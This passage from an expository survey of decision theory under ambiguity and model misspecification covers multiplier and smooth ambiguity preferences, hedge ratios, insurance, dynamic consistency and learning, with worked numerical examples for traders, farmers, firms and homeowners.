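An observer who assumed a single penalty would divide the whole variance, W + B, by one number θ′. Write R for B/(W + B), the share of the variance that comes from disagreement between the models. Hashidate calls this the act's exposure to disagreement. The observer would find

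1/θ′ = (1 − R)/λ + R/ξ

So the apparent penalty is a blend whose proportions depend on the act. The next table shows the investor with two forecasts again, now with λ = 1 and ξ = 3.

| Claim pays in | Exposure R | Two-layer value | θ′ from the formula | Exact θ′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 0.210 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Boom | 0.099 | 0.255 | 1.071 | 1.062 |
| Crash | 0.099 | 0.255 | 1.071 | 1.062 |
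| Boom or crash | 0 | 0.584 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The forecasts disagree about the probability of a boom and of a crash, but both give "boom or crash" a probability of 70%. Their disagreement therefore affects a bet on a boom or a bet on a crash, but not a single bet that pays in either case. The same investor seems slightly less cautious about a boom than about a normal year, and no single penalty and reference model reproduce all four values. Hashidate proves that this always happens if there are exactly two models and at least three states.

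The gap can be much larger than in this example. Suppose the trader holds the unhedged position for twelve months, the months are independent, and the same volatility model is right throughout. Good and bad months partly cancel, so W grows by a factor of 12, but the error from using the wrong model is the same every month, so B grows by a factor of 144. Exposure rises from 4% to about 33%. For positions small enough for the approximation to hold, the apparent penalty falls from about $294,000 to $100,000. An economist who estimated the penalty from one-month positions and applied it to a twelve-month position would underestimate the trader's caution by almost a factor of three.

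In some settings, however, a single penalty is a good approximation. With only two states, as in the trader's one-month problem, every act has the same exposure. This is also true if μ is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard Bayesian prior for unknown probabilities. If that prior is as strong as nine earlier observations, R is 10% for every act. In both cases, the single-penalty and two-penalty criteria differ only in higher-order terms. Where exposure varies between acts, the variation can in principle reveal λ and ξ separately.

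The expansion also shows what the criterion implies for Ellsberg's choices. A bet with agreed odds is worth about mean − (W + B)/(2λ). A bet with disputed odds but the same predictive distribution is worth less by about ½·B·(1/ξ − 1/λ), which is positive only if ξ is below λ. With λ = 1 and ξ = 3, the investor pays 0.255 for the claim on a boom but would pay only 0.250 if both forecasts agreed on a 35% chance, so disagreement makes the claim more attractive. This odd-looking result follows from applying the same λ to the agreed odds. A person who has counted the balls in the known urn has little reason to distrust its composition, and can still prefer that urn if λ is higher for it.

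### What the axioms are about

In Strzalecki's axioms, each act pays a lottery with known odds in each state. Hansen and Sargent take the state to be the parameter of a statistical model, such as the trader's 40% or 60%, and the lottery to be the outcome that the model generates. The uncertain probabilities of states are then weights on models, and the penalty falls on changes in those weights. Under this reading, the axioms for multiplier preferences describe exponential smooth ambiguity preferences. The person doubts only the prior over models and fully trusts each model. Hansen and Sargent had introduced multiplier preferences to express doubt about the models themselves. To include that doubt again, they let the odds of the lotteries be uncertain too and give this uncertainty its own penalty.

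Decision theorists usually prefer states that someone can eventually verify, but nobody ever observes a parameter. Hansen and Sargent reply that this is normal in econometrics, where uncertainty about parameters matters most.

Their argument does not contradict Strzalecki's theorem, because the axioms do not specify what a state is. If the states are calm and turbulent months, the same axioms describe doubt about the probability of turbulence. But the choice of states has a large effect on the position's value. With a penalty parameter of $40,000, the unhedged position is worth −$17,351 if the states are the two kinds of month and −$795 if they are the two volatility models.

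### An application to climate policy

Ghirri and colleagues apply Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues' worst-model criterion to the choice of a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that the world may emit by 2100. They form ten structured models by combining five large models of the economy and energy system with two views of climate damage, one in which warming lowers the level of output and one in which it slows growth. The maxmin rule chooses a looser budget than expected utility does, because one of the five models predicts very high costs of cutting emissions. As fear of misspecification increases, the best budget becomes tighter than under the maxmin rule, and when the fear is high, net emissions reach zero by 2050. The two kinds of caution have opposite effects because the maxmin rule compares only the average result under each model, while a finite λ also penalises the spread within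 each model, and the spread of possible climate damages widens quickly with warming. When Ghirri and colleagues replace the uncertain damage parameters with their best estimates, the chosen policy becomes noticeably laxer. They try a wide range of values for the fear of misspecification instead of estimating it, so their results support a tighter budget than the maxmin rule gives but not any particular figure.

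## How doubt about the model changes a one-time hedge

The small-stakes formula, mean − ½·(W/λ + B/ξ), also gives the size of a hedge. Until now the trader could only buy the second option in full or not at all, but most people who hedge can choose any amount. Doubt about the models may increase, reduce or not change the amount they buy, depending mainly on whether the instrument gains under the models in which the exposure loses.

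### Deriving the hedge ratio

Let Y be the payoff of the exposure and X the payoff of one unit of the instrument, net of its cost. With a hedge ratio of h, the whole position pays Y + hX. Its within-model and between-model variances are

W(Y) + 2h·CovW + h²·W(X)

B(Y) + 2h·CovB + h²·B(X)

CovW is the covariance of Y and X within a model, averaged over the models. CovB is the covariance across models of their means. Putting both variances into the small-stakes formula and setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives

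E(X) − [CovW + h·W(X)]/λ − [CovB + h·B(X)]/ξ = 0

and therefore

h = [ E(X) − CovW/λ − CovB/ξ ] / [ W(X)/λ + B(X)/ξ ]

For example, suppose a farmer gives equal weight to two forecasts of next season's crop prices, one of a glut and one of a shortage. Under the glut forecast, the farmer's income averages $1,000 less than its overall mean, and a contract that gains when prices fall earns $1,000 on average. Under the shortage forecast, both signs reverse. With amounts in thousands of dollars, E(X) = 0, B(X) = 1 and CovB = −1. Local weather makes the contract an imperfect hedge under either forecast, with W(X) = 4 and CovW = −2. Income has a within-model variance of 4.

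| Penalties | Hedge ratio | Within-model variance left | Between-model variance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ infinite (no ambiguity aversion) | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.25 |
| ξ = λ | 0.60 | 3.04 | 0.16 |
| ξ = λ/3 | 0.71 | 3.18 | 0.08 |
| ξ close to 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

Half a contract minimises the variance within each forecast, and one whole contract makes average income the same under both. If E(X) is zero, the hedge ratio is always a weighted average of these two values, −CovW/W(X) and −CovB/B(X), with weights proportional to W(X)/λ and B(X)/ξ. A farmer who is three times as averse to disagreement between the forecasts as to variance within a forecast accepts more variance within each forecast so that average income depends less on which one is right.

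### When the formula is exact

Hara and Honda (2018), in *Implied Ambiguity*, study a case in which the formula holds exactly for stakes of any size. Payoffs are normal under every model, all models share the same covariances, and the second-order prior on the means is normal. Each model's multiplier value is then m − σ²/(2λ), where only the mean m differs between models. Averaging over a normal m with the exponential φ subtracts a further B/(2ξ).

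In other cases the formula is an approximation. The farmer has only two forecasts, so the prior is not normal. If payoffs are normal under each forecast and λ is 10, the exact ratios in the last two rows are still 0.71 and 1.00. But if λ is 1, they are 0.68 and 0.75. The hedge then stays well below a whole contract even with extreme ambiguity aversion, because the worst available model is the glut forecast, whose average is only moderately bad, while a normal prior always includes a worse model.

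The formula also leaves out disagreement about variances. An exposure with the same mean under every model has no between-model variance, even if it is far more volatile under some models than others. Someone with a finite λ and a finite ξ would still worry about the models under which it is more volatile.

### When doubt raises or lowers the hedge

Suppose that both penalties equal θ. The hedge ratio becomes

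h = [ θ·E(X) − Cov(Y, X) ] / Var(X)

with the covariance and the variance taken under the predictive distribution. If E(X) is zero, θ drops out, leaving the ratio that minimises predictive variance. The farmer buys 0.60 of a contract whether the doubt is mild or severe. More doubt makes the hedge more valuable (halving θ doubles what the farmer would pay for access to the contract) but does not change how much of it to buy.

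Doubt changes the ratio if the instrument has an expected cost or profit. If the contract loses $500 on average, the ratio is 0.6 − 0.1·θ, which rises from zero to 0.60 as doubt grows and θ falls from 6 to zero. If it earns $500 on average, the ratio falls from 1.20 to 0.60 over the same range. In both cases, greater doubt shrinks the part of the position that responds to expected profit and leaves the part that offsets risk unchanged.

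If the trader must hedge fully or not at all, the trader hedges only when θ is below about $399,000. If the trader can choose how much to hedge, buying starts when θ falls to about $799,000, and the trader holds half a unit when θ is $400,000. With two volatility models, λ = $400,000 and ξ = $40,000, the ratio is about 0.63.

With separate penalties, lowering ξ moves the ratio towards −CovB/B(X), and lowering λ moves it towards −CovW/W(X). So greater ambiguity aversion increases the hedge if the current ratio is below −CovB/B(X), and reduces it if the ratio is above. The next table compares three contracts the farmer might use, all with a mean of zero, W(X) = 4 and B(X) = 1.

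| Contract | CovW | CovB | ξ infinite | ξ = λ | ξ = λ/3 | ξ close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains on average in a glut | −2 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Average gain unrelated to the farmer's average income | −3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Loses on average in a glut | −2 | +1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.14 | −1.00 |

The first two contracts have the same predictive variance and the same predictive covariance with income, so a farmer with equal penalties treats them as interchangeable. But when ξ is λ/3, the first is worth almost three times as much as the second. The second reduces risk under every model, but its average payoff is uncertain and offsets none of the uncertainty about the farmer's income. The third contract is better than no hedge under either forecast alone. But it loses money on average under the same forecast as the farmer does, so a farmer who is averse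 enough to ambiguity would rather sell it than buy it.

This suggests that a hedger should check more than the historical correlation between an exposure and an instrument. That correlation mixes the two covariances and may come mostly from movements within each model, in which case it would be little help in predicting what the instrument will do if the preferred model is wrong.

### Robust mean–variance preferences

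Under the Arrow–Pratt approximation, the premium a person would pay to avoid a small risk is half the variance times the coefficient of risk aversion. In *Alpha as Ambiguity*, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Ruffino (2013) derived the equivalent approximation for smooth ambiguity preferences, which adds a separate term for ambiguity. The resulting robust mean–variance preferences have the same form as the formula used here.

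In this literature, 1/λ usually measures risk aversion instead of distrust of each model, which changes what it means to be neutral towards ambiguity. A risk-averse person who is neutral towards ambiguity dislikes both kinds of variance equally, so Hara and Honda define neutrality as ξ = λ. Under their definition, the farmer's neutral ratio is 0.60, and someone who chose 0.50 would count as ambiguity-loving. The formula is the same, but the claim that ambiguity aversion raises a hedge is clear only if the neutral ratio is specified.

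Hara and Honda also show, developing a point of Epstein's, that the amount of ambiguity cannot be fully separated from people's attitude to it by looking at their portfolios. Suppose the farmer's neighbour attributes twice as much of the contract's variance, and of its covariance with income, to disagreement between forecasts, so that W(X) = 3, B(X) = 2, CovW = −1 and CovB = −2. If the neighbour is only twice as averse to disagreement as to ordinary variance, they choose 5/7, or 0.71, just as the farmer with ξ = λ/3 does. If they also have the same λ, their choices would match whatever the contract's expected profit.

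### Firms that sell their output forward

A forward contract fixes the price of a later sale in advance. In *Ambiguity and the Value of Hedging*, Wong (2015) considers a firm that must decide how much to produce before it knows the market price. The firm can sell any amount forward at an unbiased price (one equal to the expected market price). It is averse to both risk and ambiguity.

Wong proves that the firm sells its entire output forward, however ambiguous the price is. When the price falls, each forward contract gains what a unit of output loses, so both targets in the hedge ratio are 1. Wong's proof does not need the small-stakes formula. A fully hedged firm earns the same profit in every state and under every model, so neither risk aversion nor ambiguity aversion gives it a reason to change its hedge.

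Production does not depend on doubt either. The firm produces until the cost of one more unit equals the forward price, because it can always sell that unit forward. Without forward contracts it would produce less. Wong shows that ambiguity makes access to the contracts more valuable, and more so as beliefs become more ambiguous or the firm more ambiguity-averse.

For example, suppose producing Q units costs Q²/2 and the forward price is 10. With forward sales, the firm makes 10 units and earns a riskless profit of 50. Suppose also that the market price has W = 0.20 and B = 0.05, the normal case applies, and λ = 1. Without forward sales, an ambiguity-neutral firm (ξ = λ) produces 8 units and would pay 10 for access to the contracts. A firm with ξ = 1/3 produces only 7.4 units and would pay 13.

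The firm sells less than its whole output forward if the forward price is below the expected market price, because hedging then has an expected cost, and more than its whole output if the forward price is above it. In the small-stakes formula, ambiguity aversion moves the hedge closer to a full one in both cases. This may not hold in general, because ambiguity aversion can raise demand for a risky asset, which here is the unhedged output.

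The full hedge is also fragile when the firm faces other risks. Osaki, Wong and Yi, in *Hedging and the Competitive Firm under Ambiguous Price and Background Risk*, add a source of income that the firm cannot hedge. It is independent of the price under each model, but the models may still link the two, for example because both depend on the state of the economy. In the small-stakes formula, the firm's hedge per unit of output becomes

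1 + (C/ξ) / [ W(P)/λ + B(P)/ξ ]

where P is the market price and C is the covariance across models between the average price and the average background income, per unit of output. With W(P) = 4, B(P) = 1, C = 1 and ξ = λ/3, the ratio is 1.43. The firm sells more than it produces because the models with low prices also predict low income from elsewhere, and the extra contracts partly make up for that. If C is negative, the firm sells less than it produces.

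Osaki and colleagues find a role for options as well. Suppose the average price is the same under every model but its variability differs, and background income is riskier under the models with more variable prices. A put option, which pays when the price falls below a set level, then has its highest average payoff under the models with the riskiest background income. If the firm is also prudent, meaning that greater risk makes it value extra income more, it buys puts on top of a full futures hedge, even if the puts are fairly priced and the firm is ambiguity-neutral. The small-stakes formula does not capture this motive because background income has the same mean under every model.

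Wong (2017) gives conditions for a full hedge when a firm hedges one exchange rate with contracts on another, and finds that the hedge includes options when these conditions fail. In another article, Wong lets the background risk multiply profit instead of adding to it, and derives conditions under which the firm produces less and hedges only part of its output. Full hedging therefore seems to be a good description of a firm that has one uncertain price and a contract on exactly that price, but few firms are in this position.

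### Insurance and precaution

Insurance is a hedge that pays only if a particular loss occurs, so some insurance theory applies directly to hedging. Ren, in *Three Essays on Insurance Demand for Ambiguous Atemporal and Temporal Risks*, shows that under smooth ambiguity, full coverage is still optimal exactly when the premium equals the expected payout. Buying insurance is not by itself a sign of doubt about the model. *Risk Aversion and Insurance Propensity* (2023) proves that a propensity to insure is equivalent to risk aversion for all continuous, transitive preferences that depend only on a payoff's distribution under one reference model, a class that includes multiplier preferences.

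Ambiguity aversion has different effects on paying to make a loss smaller and paying to make it less likely. Economists call the first self-insurance (a sprinkler system, for example) and the second self-protection (safer wiring). Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, compare them using a distorted loss probability:

p̂ = Σ μ(q)·φ′(U(q))·p(q) / Σ μ(q)·φ′(U(q))

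where p(q) is the probability of the loss under model q and U(q) is the person's expected utility under that model. Since φ′ is larger where expected utility is lower, p̂ exceeds the average probability. An ambiguity-averse person makes small adjustments as if they were ambiguity-neutral and believed p̂.

Suppose a homeowner will have $40,000 without a fire and $10,000 after one. Utility is the square root of wealth measured in units of $10,000. Two equally weighted models give a fire a probability of 10% and 30%, and ξ is 0.2. The average probability is 20% but p̂ is 24.6%. At the margin, the homeowner is willing to pay the following:

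| Purchase | Ambiguity-neutral | Ambiguity-averse |
|---|---|---|
| $1 of extra wealth after a fire | $0.33 | $0.40 |
| Cutting the probability by one percentage point under both models | $333 | $321 |
| Cutting the probability by a twentieth under both models | $333 | $395 |

Insurance and self-insurance become more attractive because they help if there is a fire, which now seems more likely. Reducing the chance of a fire by one percentage point is worth the same number of utils as before, since the reduction is the same under both models. But the homeowner has to pay for it even if a fire happens anyway, when money is scarce, and now gives that possibility more weight, so they would pay slightly less for it.

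The last row follows a case studied by Arthur Snow, in which precaution reduces the probability by the same proportion under every model. A cut of a twentieth lowers 10% to 9.5% and 30% to 28.5%. This narrows the gap between the models' probabilities, so the ambiguity-averse homeowner pays more for the precaution. If precaution widened the gap instead, the homeowner would pay even less than in the second row.

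With more than two states, the result from Alary and colleagues requires that the models disagree only about the probability of one loss state and that wealth in that state be sufficiently low. The timing of the payment also matters. In *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention*, Berger (2014) finds that ambiguity aversion raises self-protection under plausible conditions when people pay for it one period before the uncertainty resolves. Because they pay in the earlier period, a fire does not make the payment harder to bear.

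*The Effect of Ambiguity on Risk Management Choices* (2015) reports an experiment that fits the version without a delay. People were more likely to buy insurance when an increase in the probability of loss was ambiguous. When insurance was unavailable, they spent more on precaution if they knew the probability than if it was ambiguous.

Uncertainty about the size of a loss can also raise demand. Aygün, Laeven and Stadje (2025), in *Higher-Order Ambiguity Attitudes*, show that people with "ambiguity prudence" buy more insurance when the amount of a possible loss is ambiguous than when they know it. The paper illustrates this trait with an urn of black, red and yellow balls in unknown proportions. An ambiguity-prudent person prefers a bet that yields utilities of 60, 60 and 240 for the three colours to one that yields 0, 180 and 180. If the reference model makes the colours equally likely,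 the bets differ only in skewness, and multiplier preferences always favour the first. With θ = 100, for instance, the first bet is worth 92.6 utils and the second 81.3.

### Which losses to cover

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that if the premium is proportional to the expected payout, the best insurance contract has a straight deductible, meaning that the policyholder bears losses up to a fixed amount and the insurer pays the rest. Alary and colleagues find that this remains true if the only ambiguity concerns whether a loss will occur, and that ambiguity aversion then lowers the deductible.

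The result fails if the models disagree about large losses in particular. In their counterexample, a person with a wealth of 3 may lose 0, 1 or 2. The probabilities of these losses are ½, ½ and 0 under one model and ¼, ¼ and ½ under the other. The insurer charges 20% more than the expected payout. For an extremely ambiguity-averse person, the best contract pays 0.41 after a loss of 1 and 1.63 after a loss of 2. The uninsured part is 0.59 for the small loss but only 0.37 for the large one, so the policyholder ends up richer after the large loss. Like the farmer's first contract, this policy pays most where it reduces the disagreement between the models.

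*Optimal insurance design of ambiguous risks* finds a milder version of the same pattern. If the models can be ranked so that each makes large losses relatively more likely than the one before, the best contract has a disappearing deductible, which shrinks as the loss grows. But the paper also shows that ambiguity aversion can reduce the best level of coverage.

The measure of distance between models also affects which losses people insure. *Distributionally Robust Insurance under Bregman-Wasserstein Divergence* (2026) uses a measure that can treat upward and downward deviations from a benchmark loss distribution differently. In one example, making the measure more sensitive to upward deviations lowers the upper limit of coverage from about 6.6 million to 4.9 million without changing the deductible. A buyer who wants protection against extreme losses therefore has to choose a suitable measure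 as well as the strength of the doubt.

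## Repeated decisions: consistency, learning and the length of a period

The farmer and the homeowner chose once, but a trader who has sold an option can change the hedge every day. Before each change, the trader gets new information, which may also change the worst-case model. A plan that was best at the start can then look wrong halfway through, even if the trader had foreseen everything that happened. Economists call preferences dynamically consistent if people who have them always want to carry out the plan they first chose.

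### When information reverses a choice

Ellsberg's single urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow", but new information can reverse this preference. Suppose someone draws a ball and announces that it is not yellow. The first bet now wins only on black and the second only on red. There may be no black balls, whereas at least a third of the balls that are not yellow must be red, so an ambiguity-averse person now prefers the second bet. If the ball had been yellow, both bets would have won. The person could therefore have predicted from the start that neither announcement would make them prefer the first bet.

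Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, work out an example with smooth ambiguity preferences, a $100 prize, φ(x) = ln(1 + x) and equal weights on all compositions of the urn. Before the announcement, "black or yellow" scores 4.21 and "red or yellow" 4.17. Afterwards, with the same weights, black scores 3.69 and red 3.98, so the preference reverses. Updating the weights with Bayes' rule narrows the gap but does not remove the reversal. A person with these preferences would pay a small amount not to hear the announcement.

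Suppose that no announcement ever reverses a choice, and that payoffs in events that can no longer happen never affect choices. The second requirement is known as consequentialism. If both hold for every possible announcement, they imply the sure-thing principle, which rules out Ellsberg's choices. Some theorists therefore give up consequentialism. For example, Hanany and Klibanoff let the updated weights depend on the plan the person chose earlier. Most applied work keeps both requirements but imposes them only for one fixed schedule of information.

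### A constant penalty or a shrinking budget

Multiplier preferences satisfy the sure-thing principle, so they extend easily to many periods. Let u_t be the utility received in period t and β the discount factor. The value of a plan is then

V_t = u_t − θ·ln E[ exp(−β·V_{t+1}/θ) ]

where E is the average under the reference model, given what the decision maker knows at t. The later periods enter this formula only through V_{t+1}, and a higher V_{t+1} in any event always raises V_t. The best plan at the start therefore contains the best continuation after every event. The worst-case model still changes with the situation, but in a way the plan has already allowed for.

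A fixed entropy budget is harder to extend to repeated decisions. Suppose a trader holds two bets, one for each of the next two months. Each yields 1 util with a reference probability of one half, and the imaginary opponent has a total budget of 0.222. If the trader plans to keep both bets, the opponent does the most damage by using half the budget on each month. This lowers both chances of winning to 0.269, so the bets are worth 0.538 utils in the worst case. If the trader plans instead to swap the second bet for a sure 0.22 utils after the first month, the opponent would use the whole budget on the first bet and lower its chance of winning to 0.18, for a total of 0.40 utils. So the trader plans to keep both.

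After the first month, a trader who gives the opponent a fresh budget of 0.222 values the second bet at 0.18 and swaps it after all, while one who carries forward the remaining 0.111 values it at 0.269 and keeps it.

Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?*, recommend carrying the budget forward. They show that merely returning to the original set of models would be even worse than a fresh budget. The opponent could claim to have given the first month's result almost no probability, which would leave almost unlimited entropy to use afterwards. They see little appeal in distorting the probability of something that has already happened. They also show that the multiplier on the budget stays constant over time, so a decision maker who fixes θ makes the same choices without tracking a budget. In the example, θ is 1 in both months.

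Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider objected that the remaining budget depends on events that might have happened but did not. Hansen and Sargent compare this dependence to habits in consumption, which also make today's preferences depend on the past. The comparison is only partly convincing, because an economist can calculate a person's habit from past spending alone, whereas the remaining budget also depends on what the person planned to do in every other event, as Hansen and Sargent acknowledge.

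### Rectangular sets of models

Epstein and Schneider (2003) proposed a different solution for maxmin preferences. Suppose the decision maker will learn which of two events, E₁ or E₂, has occurred. The set C of models is rectangular if it has the form

C = { α·p₁ + (1 − α)·p₂ : α in [α_min, α_max], p₁ in C₁, p₂ in C₂ }

where α is the probability of E₁, and C₁ and C₂ are sets of models for what happens after each event. Every allowed value of α can go with every model in C₁ and every model in C₂. The worst case after E₁ is then the same whether the person works it out beforehand or afterwards, and maxmin choices are consistent for this schedule of information.

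If a set of models is not rectangular, Epstein and Schneider add models until it is. In Ellsberg's urn, the probability that the ball is not yellow is between 1/3 and 1, and so is the probability that it is red once yellow is ruled out. The expanded set allows every combination of the two, including one in which both are 1 and all 90 balls are red. That model contradicts the known fact that 30 balls are red, but it is now the worst case for "black or yellow", whose maxmin value falls from two thirds of the prize to zero. The person therefore prefers "red or yellow" from the start, which is consistent over time but is no longer Ellsberg's choice.

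Epstein and Schneider distinguish the models a person considers possible from the set that represents the person's preferences, so they see no contradiction if the second set contains a model that is not believable. Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, are less willing to accept such models. They want decision makers to be able to check whether the worst-case model is believable, as the statistician I. J. Good recommended. They also want plans to be admissible, meaning that no other plan does at least as well under every original model and better under one. If the worst-case model is an added one, it may not be believable, and the plan that is best against it may not be admissible.

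Their objection is strongest when relative entropy defines the set. Suppose the share price can end the first month in any of 20 ranges, each with a reference probability of 5%, and the total entropy budget is 0.111. The opponent could leave the first month's probabilities unchanged and use the whole budget after one range. Entropy after that range is weighted by its 5% probability, so it can reach 0.111/0.05 = 2.22. Making a turbulent second month certain instead of 50% likely takes only 0.69. The original budget allows this change after any one range, but a rectangular set has to allow it after all 20 at once.

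The opponent can also make the range less likely. If its probability falls to 0.1%, the entropy available afterwards rises to about 65. Hansen and Sargent prove that this entropy has no limit when the reference probability of the event is below 1 − exp(−η), where η is the budget. Here that threshold is 10.5%. In continuous time, a large distortion adds almost no relative entropy if it is brief enough, so the expanded set includes every model whose relative entropy is finite over a finite interval, and the maxmin rule becomes far too cautious to be useful.

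They recommend a rectangular set only for the structured models, such as one in which a parameter can take any value in a certain range in each period. A relative entropy penalty then covers departures from those models. This keeps plans consistent, and the decision maker can still check whether the worst structured model is plausible.

Rectangularity also assumes that the set stays the same. *The Price of Relearning* (2026) studies people who rebuild their sets as they learn. Each person plays a game against their future selves, choosing the best action now given what those selves will do. The paper proves that this game has an equilibrium when there are finitely many histories and actions.

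### Recursive smooth ambiguity and learning

In 2009 Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji extended their smooth model to many periods by working backwards:

V_t = u_t + β·φ⁻¹( Σ μ_t(q)·φ( Σ q(s)·V_{t+1}(s) ) )

The weights μ_t are the second-order prior, updated with Bayes' rule. In each period, the decision maker treats the next period's values as payoffs and applies the smooth rule to them. The preferences are consistent for the same reason as recursive multiplier preferences.

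However, the value of a whole plan generally no longer has the original smooth form. Savochkin and colleagues study when a preference can have both the recursive form and the original one, given a fixed two-stage schedule of information. Unless only one stage is ambiguous, φ must be exponential, and the weights must make the ranking of bets within an event independent of how likely the event was. So recursive preferences depend on when information arrives. For example, someone who expects to hear whether Ellsberg's ball is yellow chooses "red or yellow" from the beginning, while someone who expects no announcement can still choose "black or yellow".

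Learning gradually reduces ambiguity. For the urn that is either 30% or 70% red, with equal weights and ξ = 0.2, the ambiguity premium on a bet on red was 0.087. If ten draws with replacement give seven reds, the weight on the 70% composition rises to about 97% and the premium falls to 0.025.

In financial markets, learning is much slower. Suppose the annual volatility of log returns is σ and the second-order prior on their average is normal, with a standard deviation of s. Bayesian updating, which Hansen and Miao review, leaves a variance after t years of

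s² / (1 + s²·t/σ²)

If σ is 20% and s is 10%, it takes four years to halve the variance and twelve to reduce it to a quarter. Observing the price every minute instead of every month does not help, because the estimate of the average depends only on the total change over the period. Ambiguity may never disappear if the economy keeps switching between hidden regimes. *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility* (2026) analyses smooth, multiplier and maxmin preferences in such an economy, where a person learns about a regime that may soon end.

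### Why the length of a period matters

A modeller has to choose how often the decision maker applies these formulas. Hansen and Miao show that this choice can make ambiguity aversion disappear.

Let each period last ε years, and suppose utility is the logarithm of wealth. Within a model, the variance of log wealth over one period is W = σ²·ε. The models disagree about the average growth rate, with a standard deviation of s, so the between-model variance is B = s²·ε². The small-stakes formula subtracts ½·(W/λ + B/ξ), and dividing by ε gives the deduction at an annual rate:

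½·( σ²/λ + s²·ε/ξ )

The first term does not depend on ε, but the second shrinks to zero as periods become shorter. The second term stays the same only if ξ shrinks in proportion to ε. The table uses σ = 20%, s = 10% and λ = 1.

| Length of period | Deduction for distrust of each model | Deduction for ambiguity, ξ = 0.25 | Deduction for ambiguity, ξ = 0.25·ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2% | 2% | 2% |
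| One month | 2% | 0.17% | 2% |
| One trading day | 2% | 0.008% | 2% |

The reason is that the opponent's penalty depends on relative entropy, and raising the weight on a bad model from 50% to 60% has a relative entropy of 0.020 whether the period is a day or a year. But the loss from the bad model over one day is only a tiny fraction of the loss over a year, so with a fixed ξ and a daily period the opponent leaves the weights almost unchanged. When the opponent instead shifts the average of the shocks within a model, the relative entropy and the loss are both proportional to the length of the period, so λ needs no adjustment.

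If ξ = ξ₀·ε, the value of growth per year in the limit of very short periods is

−ξ₀·ln Σ μ(q)·exp(−m(q)/ξ₀) − σ²/(2λ)

where m(q) is the average growth of log wealth under model q. The first part is the exponential smooth rule applied to growth rates instead of outcomes. Learning makes the total deduction for ambiguity a little larger, because a bad month reduces the growth forecast as well as wealth. With a normal second-order prior and a horizon of one year, the total is 2.25%, compared with 2% for a single decision.

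Hansen and Miao compare this scaling to discounting. The discount factor for one day is almost 1, but people still discount the future at the same annual rate. Similarly, ξ can go to zero without ambiguity aversion becoming infinite. They also admit that there is no perfect way to transfer ambiguity parameters between settings, and that the adjustment at first looks ad hoc. It still seems sensible, because without it a decision maker's caution would depend on the length of the period an economist chose for the model.

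An estimate of ξ means little unless the period length is given. A value of 0.25 in an annual model corresponds to about 0.021 in a monthly one, while estimates of λ and of ordinary risk aversion don't depend on the period. The shortcut of averaging the candidate models, which is exact only when ξ = λ, also depends on the period. If ξ and λ are equal in an annual model, ξ is only a twelfth of λ in the corresponding monthly model, and the shortcut no longer works.

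### Doubt that grows with unexplained evidence

So far, λ has been constant, although a trader whose models keep failing has good reason to trust them less. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, lets the evidence determine it. The decision maker updates the weights on structured models with Bayes' rule and ranks actions by the average of their multiplier values. After t observations,

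λ_t = c·t / LLR_t

where c is a constant. LLR_t is the log of a likelihood ratio that compares the best-fitting model in a much wider class with the best structured model. It measures how much of the evidence the structured models leave unexplained.

Suppose the trader's two models give turbulence a probability of 40% and 60%, but 80% of months are turbulent. The trader learns that the 60% model fits better, but each month still adds 0.092 to the log likelihood ratio on average, so λ settles at about 11c. If the true figure is 62%, each month adds only 0.0008. λ then settles at about 1,200c, and the trader has almost no doubt even though both models are still wrong.

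Lanzani argues for this rule on the basis of two requirements: the average long-run payoff should come close to what the decision maker could guarantee whatever happened, and doubt should cause almost no extra loss when the structured models are nearly right. With a suitable c, the rule meets both. In some problems, no rule that is systematically more lenient or more demanding meets both. Lenient decision makers whose choices settle down end up maximising expected utility under the best-fitting wrong model. Demanding ones treat early failures as long-run failures and end up following an extreme form of the maxmin rule.

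Behaviour may never settle under the proposed rule. Lanzani considers a central bank whose model overlooks that an aggressive policy makes inflation more variable. A cautious policy produces data that the model explains well, so the bank's doubts fade and it tries the aggressive policy. Inflation then varies more than the model predicts, so the bank's doubts return and it goes back to the cautious policy. If c is small enough, no single policy is stable. These cycles arise only when actions affect the evidence, so a small trader, who sees the same prices whether hedged or not, would not go through them.

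More doubt can make decisions better or worse. It helps taxpayers who mistake their average tax rate for the rate on extra income and so work too much. Working more exposes more income to the uncertain rate, so doubt makes them work less. But doubt harms buyers who overlook that sellers with better goods ask for more. These buyers already bid too little, and doubt makes a bid of zero more attractive because its payoff is certain.

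Lanzani's decision makers consider only the current period. If they looked ahead, the problem of inconsistent plans could return, because λ would change as they learned. *Nonconcave Portfolio Choice under Smooth Ambiguity* (2026) combines Bayesian learning with consistent plans by rewriting smooth preferences in a robust form. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies people with no such doubts, who draw a model at random from their current beliefs and act on it.

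### Players who distrust their own conjectures

When the evidence comes from other people's choices, doubt changes what counts as an equilibrium. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player does what is best given their beliefs about the others, and nothing they observe contradicts those beliefs. The beliefs may be wrong about actions the player never sees. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) extends this idea to players who suspect that all their beliefs are only approximations.

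When players trust their beliefs, every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, because correct beliefs never conflict with the evidence. Formenti shows that this can fail when players distrust their beliefs. Suppose a Nash equilibrium requires a player to be indifferent between a sure 0.5 utils and an action that pays 1 util half the time and nothing otherwise, depending on the opponent's move. A player with θ = 1 values the second action at only 0.380, even if their belief about the opponent is exactly right. They always choose the sure payoff, so the equilibrium cannot hold.

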